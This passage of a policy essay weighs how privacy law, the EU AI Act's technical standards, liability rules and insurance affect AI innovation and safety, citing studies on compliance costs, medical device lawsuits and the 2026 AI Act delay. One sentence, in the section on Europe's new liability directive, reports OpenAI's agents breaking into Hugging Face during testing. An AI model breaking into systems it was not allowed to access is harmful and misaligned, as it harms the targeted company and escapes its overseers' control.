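Much of the cost of complying with a rule like the GDPR is fixed, so it hardly depends on how much a firm sells. A privacy policy and the legal advice behind it cost about the same for ten thousand users as for ten million. If compliance costs €100,000 a year, that is 10 per cent of revenue for a firm that earns €1 million, but 0.01 per cent for one that earns €1 billion. The largest American companies spent an average of $16 million each preparing for the GDPR, according to figures Bradford cites, but this was a far smaller share of their revenue than many startups had to spend.

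The fines also weigh more heavily on small firms. The maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is larger, so it is €20 million for any firm with revenue below €500 million. A firm with revenue of €2 million a year could in theory be fined ten times that amount. Regulators rarely impose fines close to the maximum. By April 2022 they had imposed 1,054 fines worth €1.6 billion in total, including €225 million from WhatsApp. But a small developer without a lawyer may not know how low the real risk is. One of the German developers in the survey had withdrawn several small apps because the legal situation was so unclear. This is deployment friction, and it would have affected that developer even if the apps had been lawful.

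When small firms leave or never start, large ones face less competition and have less reason to innovate. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025) overstates the burden on small firms when it says that only large firms can afford to comply with the GDPR and the AI Act. Six in seven of the German developers surveyed had not withdrawn any app, although the survey covered only those still in business.

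A company with two employees can hold sensitive data on millions of people, so exempting small firms could leave many people unprotected. Regulators could instead make compliance cheaper. Meyers and de Streel want official guidance to work as a safe harbour, protecting firms that follow it. Small firms could then spend less on legal advice. They also warn that a rule can be too weak, imposing compliance costs without changing what firms do. Bradford similarly criticises the GDPR because regulators were slow to enforce it, so firms may have paid to comply while the public got less privacy than the law was meant to provide.

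### Does this explain Europe's technology gap?

Even if the GDPR did all this damage, it may explain little of why Europe has so few large technology companies. Bradford blames other causes, such as fragmented markets and shallow capital markets, and in a later summary adds inflexible labour law. Amazon began by selling books to a huge English-speaking market, while a European bookseller would have faced many languages and national rules. European startups can usually raise their first money at home but often need American investors for later rounds. Immigrants founded or co-founded about 55 per cent of American billion-dollar startups. Dismissing staff is harder in much of Europe, which makes startups more cautious about offering generous pay. Several EU countries, unlike California, also enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

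Bradford's own warning about comparing countries applies to this explanation. Europe and the United States differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

Bradford's argument is still compatible with the venture capital study, because the two concern different questions. Europe's languages and bankruptcy laws did not suddenly change in May 2018, so they can't explain a fall in investment that began then. The GDPR came too late to explain why Amazon and Google started in the United States in the 1990s.

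A rough calculation suggests that most of the gap between American and European AI investment would remain without the GDPR. Bradford reports that American companies invest six times as much in AI as European ones. In the early draft of their study, Jia and colleagues estimate that EU venture funding fell by $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million per week in each country and technology category, or about 15 per cent. If AI investment fell by the same share, American companies would still have invested about five times as much as European ones without the GDPR. The draft's separate figures for the number of deals and the money per deal would together imply a fall of about half. In that case, European companies would have invested twice as much without the law, but still only a third as much as American ones.

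The causes are also hard to separate. After the GDPR, American investors led fewer European deals and made fewer on their own, according to *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025). Since European startups depend on American money to grow, a privacy law can worsen the shortage of capital that Bradford blames. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) identifies both the incomplete single market and fragmented, sometimes low-quality regulation as causes.

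Bradford also argues that privacy rules can create new markets. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether they wanted apps to track them. Meta expected to lose billions of dollars a year, while Apple's own advertising revenue rose. This shows that privacy can be profitable, but Apple was already a very large company, and Bradford attributes the change partly to business strategy, not only to EU law. European lawmakers had hoped the GDPR would produce a thriving European industry in privacy technology, but Meyers and de Streel say it has not.

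### Rules written for AI

China's rules for generative AI, which require a content review as well as the security assessment, offer a more direct test. Abiri reports that Baidu's Ernie Bot was delayed by six months, citing another scholar who relied on Chinese media reports. The rules took effect in August 2023, and by 4 September eleven companies reportedly had approval. If Baidu was one of them, it spent only a few weeks under the rules and most of the six months waiting for the government to settle them, a wait that a faster review would not have shortened.

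Approvals then became routine. Regulators had approved more than 40 models by January 2024, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The system can therefore handle many applications, but these totals don't measure how long each one took, how many failed or how many companies never applied.

Chinese AI also improved quickly under these rules. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Registration was not enough to stop Chinese companies from catching up, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment.

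China's approval rules may still have slowed its developers, since nobody knows how fast they would have moved without them. Catching up is also easier than leading, because researchers change jobs and many developers publish their models. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. The rules control the release of a model to the public, and a company can go on training better models while it waits for approval. They may therefore mainly slow adoption and have almost no effect on frontier capability. Approval is also not evidence that a model is safer. Abiri notes that China's system still prioritizes ideological control, so a model can fail for political reasons unrelated to user harm.

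The recent evidence on the EU's AI Act is mostly predictions and complaints. EPICENTER predicted in 2025 that the Act would be even more complex than the GDPR. Meyers and de Streel wrote in September 2026 that critics often accuse it of creating disproportionate barriers for European AI companies. The EU has postponed some of the Act's main duties, so a study of investment like Jia and colleagues' would mostly show how investors respond to the costs they expect from those duties. With the GDPR, the larger fall in investment came only once the law applied.

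## Do technical standards remove delay or add to it?

The EU postponed the AI Act's main duties partly because the technical standards firms needed were not ready. A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, test or manage a product. A good standard can shorten the time between building a working system and lawfully selling it, without making the system less safe. But when a law relies on standards that don't exist yet, firms have to wait for them or guess how to comply.

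### One specification in place of many

Suppose a company sells a sepsis-warning tool to 50 hospitals, and each hospital sends its own questionnaire about the training data, testing and security. If each questionnaire takes 40 hours to answer, the company spends 2,000 hours. If all the hospitals instead accepted a certificate that the tool meets a common standard, the company might spend 400 hours getting the certificate and 5 hours per hospital on local questions, or 650 hours in total. With only five customers, the questionnaires would take 200 hours and the certificate route 425. On these numbers, the standard saves time only with 12 or more hospitals, so a firm with fewer customers would lose time if it had to get the certificate.

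Standards can also settle what a vague law means. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, which are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. A company selling CV-sorting software across the EU could face 27 national views of what counts as accurate enough. It risks a fine if it guesses too low and pays for unnecessary tests if it guesses too high. A standard that specifies which errors to measure, and on what data, removes much of this deployment friction. It also makes the product safer if the company would otherwise have guessed too low.

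### From a legal duty to a presumption

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act, it works like this:

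1. Lawmakers set a broad duty, such as human oversight of high-risk systems.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard that covers the duty.
3. Experts in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, draft the standard. Commission officials attend meetings but do not vote or draft.
4. The draft goes to a public enquiry, where national members and others can comment, and then normally to a formal vote.
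5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. Authorities must then presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

This last step, the presumption of conformity, shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. It protects a firm less than a complete safe harbour would, since an authority can still show that the firm doesn't comply. Firms don't have to use the standard, but a firm that complies in another way has to prove it.

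### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. Its request now covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. The Commission then revised its request. The new deadline was August 2025 according to the same timeline, but August 2026 according to slides from the Council of the EU. Only one of the standards was ready by August 2026.

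In October 2025 the two organisations took emergency measures, which they announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the organisations would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

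The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, so it now gives a presumption of conformity. The other harmonised standards were still in development that month. The Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from JTC 21, but some have a different purpose, such as one on the competence of AI ethicists.

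EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which concerns how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything". The requirements for the AI system itself are in other articles, and the standards for those articles are unfinished.

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023. The Commission asked for a new one because the international standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's. The new standard should match the law more closely, but developing it took longer than adopting the existing one would have, and firms that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 will have to check what else the Act requires.

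Slow committees are only partly to blame for the delay, because the EU also set a short deadline. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At the average pace, standards requested in May 2023 would arrive in 2029. The original deadline for the AI standards allowed less than two years, about a third of the usual time, although experts still disagree about how to test AI products. EN 18286 took just over three years from the first request.

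### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Parliament voted in June 2026 to delay the Act's high-risk duties, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July, six days before many of those duties would have applied. For uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned.

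Lawmakers gave several reasons for the delay in the amendment's preamble. Standards were late, but so were guidance and the "common specifications" that the Commission can write as a substitute. Governments had also been slow to set up national authorities and the system for assessing products, so firms in some countries might have had no authority to deal with even if every standard had been ready. The preamble therefore confirms that missing standards helped cause the delay, but not that they would have caused it alone.

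The high-risk duties could legally have applied without standards, since standards are voluntary, but this would have been expensive for some manufacturers. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. A single missing standard can therefore force the manufacturer to pay an outside body to assess the product.

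Some critics wanted lawmakers to change the duties themselves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly bought the EU more time. To reduce duplication, the amendment does tell the Commission to request standards that would help firms comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. But these standards must build on AI standards that JTC 21 has not finished, so firms may wait even longer for this help.

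The delay will also weaken safety after the new deadlines have passed. If a company launches a high-risk system before the duties apply, the system is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies. CV-sorting software that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet the requirements, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case the company has until August 2030 to comply. The exemption rewards companies for launching early and may discourage them from making major safety improvements later, since a significant redesign would end it.

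The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. If the remaining standards arrive at the end of 2026 and the Commission takes as long to cite them, makers of hiring software will have about eight months to apply them before the duties take effect.

### A code in place of standards

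For general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026. It points developers instead to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code over about nine months, in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society, and finished in July 2025. By August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

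The code arrived much sooner than the standards but gives firms less protection. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty. But only harmonised standards can provide a presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding legal act. In February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines.

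It is hard to tell whether signing the code has changed what companies do. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models should assess severe risks, describe how they will reduce them and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks for managing such risks before the code existed, so having one now is not evidence that the code worked. Comparing signatories with Meta, which did not sign, would not settle it either, because companies already following most of the code had more reason to sign, and Meta has to obey the same law. Better evidence would be a practice that began or clearly improved after a company signed, such as earlier testing or faster incident reports. The Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026, so there has been little time for enforcement to change their behaviour.

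### What earlier standards did for firms

The effect of standards on innovation seems to depend on the market. Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, used a survey of German firms to study how efficiently they innovate. In highly uncertain markets, formal standards were associated with higher efficiency and regulation with lower. In settled markets, the pattern was reversed. One explanation is that in a fast-changing market, regulators know much less than firms about what will work, so experts from industry write better rules. In a settled market, established firms know which requirements would burden their rivals and can push for those.

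AI is an uncertain market, so this result favours standards over detailed legislation. But a harmonised standard mixes the two, because industry experts write it and the law then gives it special force. The study gives a reason to expect that standards may help AI firms innovate, but it did not measure safety, so it does not show whether their products will harm fewer people.

Research on the ISO 9000 family of quality management standards is closer to EN 18286, since those standards also concern a company's procedures. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American manufacturing plants over 11 years. Plants grew faster after certification, especially where buyers had trouble judging suppliers, as the theory of markets for lemons predicts. However, improvements in the plants' operations did not explain the growth. Buyers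 apparently rewarded the certificate itself, which encourages companies to adopt the standard but doesn't mean that their products improved.

Levine and Toffel (2010) also looked at safety in *Quality Management and Job Quality*. In a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, they compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching similar companies reduces this selection effect but does not remove it. The study also measured injuries to workers, whereas the AI Act is mainly meant to protect the people on whom firms use AI.

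There is little comparable evidence for AI management standards. Firms that sell certification or compliance software advertise faster sales and easier audits, but they profit if customers believe them. IBM's figure for the time it saved with shared data standards is self-reported. EN 18286 is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on sales, audits or incidents.

### Who writes the standards, and what they miss

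Large companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It also wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Commission replied that the standards organisations were mainly responsible for the drafting, and it had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the affiliations. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in November, but also asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

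Even without bad intentions, a large company can tilt a standard in its favour, because its experts will naturally recommend the methods they know. Those methods cost their employer nothing to adopt and may cost a startup a great deal. Other groups also take part, and according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But the emergency measures of October 2025 make broad participation harder, because a small group finishes the drafts and late objections may have to wait for the next version. Standards bodies also usually charge for copies, so a small firm may have to pay to find out what a standard requires. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would make standards that support EU law free to read.

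Standards can also lock in methods that turn out to be bad. The first Wi-Fi standard, from 1997, included an encryption method called WEP. Cryptographers showed how to break it in 2001, but by then manufacturers had built it into many devices, and the full replacement did not arrive until 2004. Because the standard also helped devices from different companies work together, it spread a useful technology along with the security flaw. A standard that required today's tests for AI accuracy or robustness could likewise lock them in, since firms would have a legal reason to keep using them after researchers found better ones.

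One way to avoid this is to specify procedures instead of methods, as EN 18286 does. A company can then adopt a better test without waiting for a new standard. But it could also follow every procedure, from documenting its data to signing off its tests, and still sell a product with a flaw like the antibiotics one in Epic's sepsis system. A data quality standard would be more likely to catch that flaw if it required developers to check that every input will be available when the model makes its prediction.

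## Does clearer liability make firms both bolder and more careful?

A court may have to decide who pays when a product that meets every standard still hurts someone. Lawmakers can change the level of liability, meaning how much of the harm firms must pay for, or its clarity, meaning how well firms can predict what they will owe. A law that exempts AI developers from all lawsuits is clear and sets the level at zero. Under a vague duty to take "reasonable care", a developer could owe nothing or enough to bankrupt it, and can't easily predict which. The hope that liability reform can lead firms to launch more products and take more care rests mainly on making liability clearer.

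### How doubt stops a worthwhile product

Suppose a general developer supplies an AI model and a specialist turns it into a tool for reading scans. The tool would earn each firm $6 million before compensation, and its errors would do $8 million of harm to patients. The tool is worth selling because the firms' combined $12 million exceeds the harm. If the law makes each firm pay half the compensation, each keeps $2 million. If the law makes the specialist pay it all, the specialist can bargain for a lower fee from the developer, and the two firms still have $4 million to share.

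Now suppose that no court has ruled on such a case, and each firm's lawyers see an 80 per cent chance that their client will have to pay the whole bill. Each firm expects to pay $6.4 million, which would leave it with a net loss of $400,000, so neither goes ahead. The lawyers' estimates can't both be right, because only one firm would pay. A clear rule would let the firms go ahead with the tool and still compensate the patients in full.

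Halving the compensation would also save the tool, since each firm would then expect to pay $3.2 million. But patients would bear $4 million of the harm, and the firms would have less reason to prevent harm.

The two firms could also agree by contract that the specialist will cover any claim against the developer. That promise is worth little if a large claim would bankrupt the specialist.

### Firms that cannot pay

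*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that the threat of bankruptcy also makes firms less careful. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because that is all they can lose.

Suppose an AI product has a 3 per cent chance of causing a $100 million accident, and $1 million of testing would cut the chance to 1 per cent. The testing is worthwhile because it prevents $2 million of expected harm. A company that could pay the full $100 million would do it. But a company with only $10 million to lose would save just $200,000 by testing, so it would skip the tests. Testing saves money only for companies with more than $50 million to lose. Raising the damages to $1 billion would not change the small company's decision, and neither would making the law clearer.

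This example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the tests meet that requirement, they remove the company's whole 3 per cent risk of having to pay, instead of two thirds of it. Testing is then worth its cost for any company with more than about $33 million at stake. Shavell proves more generally that negligence rules make some firms take proper care when they are too poor for strict liability to do so. But a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, so it may sell too much of a risky product.

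Firms with few assets may also launch products that nobody should sell. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company would bear only a small part of them.

### Liability and research

Porter argued that strict environmental rules help firms compete, but in 1990 he called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". The evidence on the level of liability mostly doesn't support him.

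*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s by what they paid for liability insurance. At low and moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs did more research on their products and introduced more new ones. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. For the average firm, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, so firms may have been redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

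But inventive firms may attract more claims. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi reports that industries with many patents have high liability costs, and concedes that cause and effect are hard to separate. He also doubts that consumers would have considered all the extra safety worth the price.

Between 1985 and 2005, many American states capped the damages that courts could award for pain and suffering and other non-financial harm. This lowered the liability of doctors, who help decide which medical devices hospitals use. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that the caps reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14 per cent. They attribute this to weaker demand from doctors, who want devices that reduce risk when they fear lawsuits. The fall was largest in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients sue most often, and statistically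 insignificant in dentistry. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general decline in invention in those states is unlikely to explain the drop.

This is good evidence that lower liability does not always encourage innovation. However, the caps had no significant effect on the most valuable patents, and the study did not measure injuries.

### When the supplier is the only one left to sue

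The clearest case of liability suppressing innovation involved doubt about who would pay. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. A maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and its suppliers faced lawsuits. Large suppliers earned little from implants and could not predict what they might owe, so many stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

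In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) used difference-in-differences to compare patents on implants with patents on other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, because the failures of those products might have discouraged inventors. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. It also fell relative to implant patenting by foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a worldwide loss of interest in implants cannot explain the whole decline. DuPont's own patenting did not fall.

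In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but did not estimate how many injuries those devices would have caused.

The exemption made the law clearer and also lowered suppliers' liability, so it's unclear from the recovery which change mattered. Implant makers remained liable, so this wasn't a general cut in liability. But when a maker goes bankrupt, as Vitek did, exempting its supplier can leave patients with nobody to sue.

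Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could face the same problem, because large suppliers serve many small firms that might go bankrupt. A developer worried about lawsuits could refuse to supply its model for medical use, much as the polymer makers withdrew. But the comparison is weaker as an argument for exempting the developer from liability, because DuPont did not design the jaw joint, whereas a model developer's training and testing affect the safety of every product built on the model. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a safety floor for the specialist alone can lead the developer to cut its safety work, and exempting developers could have a similar effect.

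### Studies that counted injuries

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, measuring safety as well as new products. When a firm faced a mass lawsuit over a type of device, it became about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The lawsuits typically lasted about seven years, and applications recovered within about two years after that. The lawsuits did not affect the firm's other types of device, and its patenting did not slow.

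Devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reports of injury and death, and serious events made up a smaller share of all their reports. Galasso and Luo had no figures for how often doctors used each device, so some of the drop in reports could reflect lower use. Firms also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. Taken at face value, these results show a trade-off between safety and new products while a lawsuit lasts. Part of the delay in new products seems avoidable, because firms may hold back a redesign for fear that a court will treat it as proof that the old design was defective.

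Two other studies that counted accidents favour lower liability. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once the aircraft were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this age limit to estimate the effect on accidents. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The manufacturers had built these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so the improvement probably came from pilots and owners taking more care. A patient whose scan is read by a hospital's AI can't reduce the risk of a misreading in this way. The study also can't show how liability affects the design of new aircraft.

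The other study, by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, compared states that limited liability with states that did not. According to Viscusi, it linked the reforms to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, between 1981 and 2000. One possible reason is that courts treat new products more harshly than familiar ones, even when the new ones are safer. But states that passed such reforms may have differed in other ways that affect accidents.

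In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) found that serious harm from some medical devices fell after their makers could no longer use regulatory compliance as a legal defence. The drop was mainly at larger firms that had more to lose.

These results conflict less than they seem to if liability works best when it falls on whoever can both prevent the harm and afford to pay for it. That was the pilot for an old plane and the large manufacturer for a medical device. None of the studies separated the effect of clearer law from the effect of a change in the amount of liability, so the case for clarity alone still rests mostly on theory and the evidence from implant suppliers.

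### Europe's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it extends to AI and other software the rule that manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it also covers psychological harm. If a case is so technical that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving it, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. This might help a patient suing over a diagnosis that an AI missed, because the patient cannot inspect the model.

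The directive therefore raises the level of liability. It should also make the law clearer, because countries may not set stricter or laxer rules than the directive's except where it allows them to. But Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's update, found that only three of the 27 countries had finished changing their laws by August, and another twelve had drafts ready. Finland and Sweden planned to make the presumptions easier for victims to use, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

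Countries may also differ on whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was released. Germany keeps this defence for most products, while Finland excludes it. This could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often can't predict how a model will behave in a new situation. The defence makes firms bolder about new technology, but victims bear the risks that nobody foresaw.

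Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A company might therefore hesitate to make a major safety update.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that, under the directive, a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes. Lost money may be one of the most common harms from AI agents, because they are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

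In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help victims who have to prove fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. They want AI firms to be liable for harm in the same way as the makers of phone chargers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act lets regulators fine companies, but it does not give victims compensation.

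Another gap is that the revised directive may not apply to a model that is not yet on the market or in service. Recent incidents exposed this gap, including one in the summer of 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should pay when AI causes harm during testing, before commercial release. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a law that covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

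### American bills and safe harbours

In the United States, most liability law comes from the states, and courts are still working out how it applies to AI. California has removed one source of doubt. Since January 2026, defendants there have been unable to avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Two bills introduced in the Senate in 2025 would take federal law in opposite directions. One, the AI LEAD Act from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Supporters of this approach argue that developers know the most about their models and can do the most to make them safer. A single federal route to court could also make the law more predictable. The argument against the bill is that there is no agreed definition of a defective design for a general model, so it could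 increase developers' liability before clarifying it.

Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, as long as the developer publishes a description of the model and its design. It would not protect reckless developers, and the professionals would remain liable to their patients and clients. That liability could increase demand for safer tools, as doctors' liability apparently did for medical devices, but only if doctors can tell from the published documents which tools are safe.

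There is a good argument for protecting firms that disclose problems. From 1999 to 2019, the American medical device regulator kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden ones did not. A firm that reveals its product's faults can therefore expect more lawsuits, which gives it a reason to reveal as little as possible.

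Disclosure alone doesn't prevent accidents, though. In the earlier example, a company that could pay the full $100 million chose to spend $1 million on testing. Suppose it could escape all liability by publishing a document that costs $100,000 to prepare. It would publish the document and skip the tests, and the chance of an accident would be 3 per cent instead of 1. If the safe harbour required the tests themselves, it would work like the negligence rule and persuade even some poorer companies to test.

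SB 813, a 2025 California bill, came closer to this second design. Its original version would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if a private body approved by the state had certified their AI. Supporters of such schemes expect expert bodies to update their requirements faster than legislatures can, and to spare firms years of waiting for court rulings. Critics fear that developers would choose the most lenient body. A certified firm would also have less reason to fix a danger that the certifier missed. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by withdrawing the protection when a firm knew about a danger and ignored it, or by letting certification count as evidence of care without ending the case.

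The closest thing to a test of such a safe harbour is *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected medical devices from many state-law claims if they had passed the strictest premarket review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits against those devices then fell, and that the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with fewer new products. This supports the view that a safe harbour can protect innovation, but their comparison did not cover injuries. The required review was also far more demanding than publishing a document.

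### What insurance can price

Insurance can make up for a firm's lack of assets, but the firms that most need it have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70 per cent of the premium on losses they would not otherwise have to pay.

The law can require companies to buy liability insurance. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets could cause a $100 million accident. If the insurer can check whether the company has tested its product, a fair premium is $3 million without testing and $1 million with it. Spending $1 million on tests saves the company $2 million in premiums, so it tests. If the insurer can't check and charges everyone the same, testing saves the company nothing. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusion more generally,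 and warns that such requirements can also keep firms with few assets but useful products out of the market. For AI, an insurer can fairly easily check that a company ran a particular test, but not how seriously its engineers take the results.

Insurers also need losses that are reasonably frequent and independent of each other. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, and between 80 and 120 in most years. It can charge each firm $10,000 plus a share of its own costs and hold a modest reserve.

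Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw that would hit them all at once. Each firm still has a 1 per cent chance of a claim, and the average annual loss is still $100 million. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $10 billion. An insurer with $1 billion could pay only a tenth of that. Insurers are already limiting their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

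Catastrophic risk is even harder to insure, because nobody has the data to set a price. For an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion, a fair premium is $1 billion a year if the annual chance is one in 1,000, and $100 million if it is one in 10,000. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help to show which chance is right, since such a run is about 99 per cent likely in the first case and 99.9 per cent likely in the second. No insurer could pay the full claim anyway. Even if the law required each developer to carry $10 billion of cover, that would be 1 per cent of the loss.

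The United States faced a version of this problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required insurance and capped the industry's total liability, leaving Congress to arrange any compensation beyond the cap. This clear limit made nuclear investment possible, but it also means that reactor owners don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents. Inspectors and licensing rules therefore have to make up for the weaker incentive to be careful.

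The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a different remedy for AI. When a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk, so the developer would pay while it was still solvent. But courts would have to estimate the same unknown probabilities as insurers, and Viscusi's main complaint about punitive damages is that firms can't predict them.

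## What did a decade of financial technology sandboxes show?

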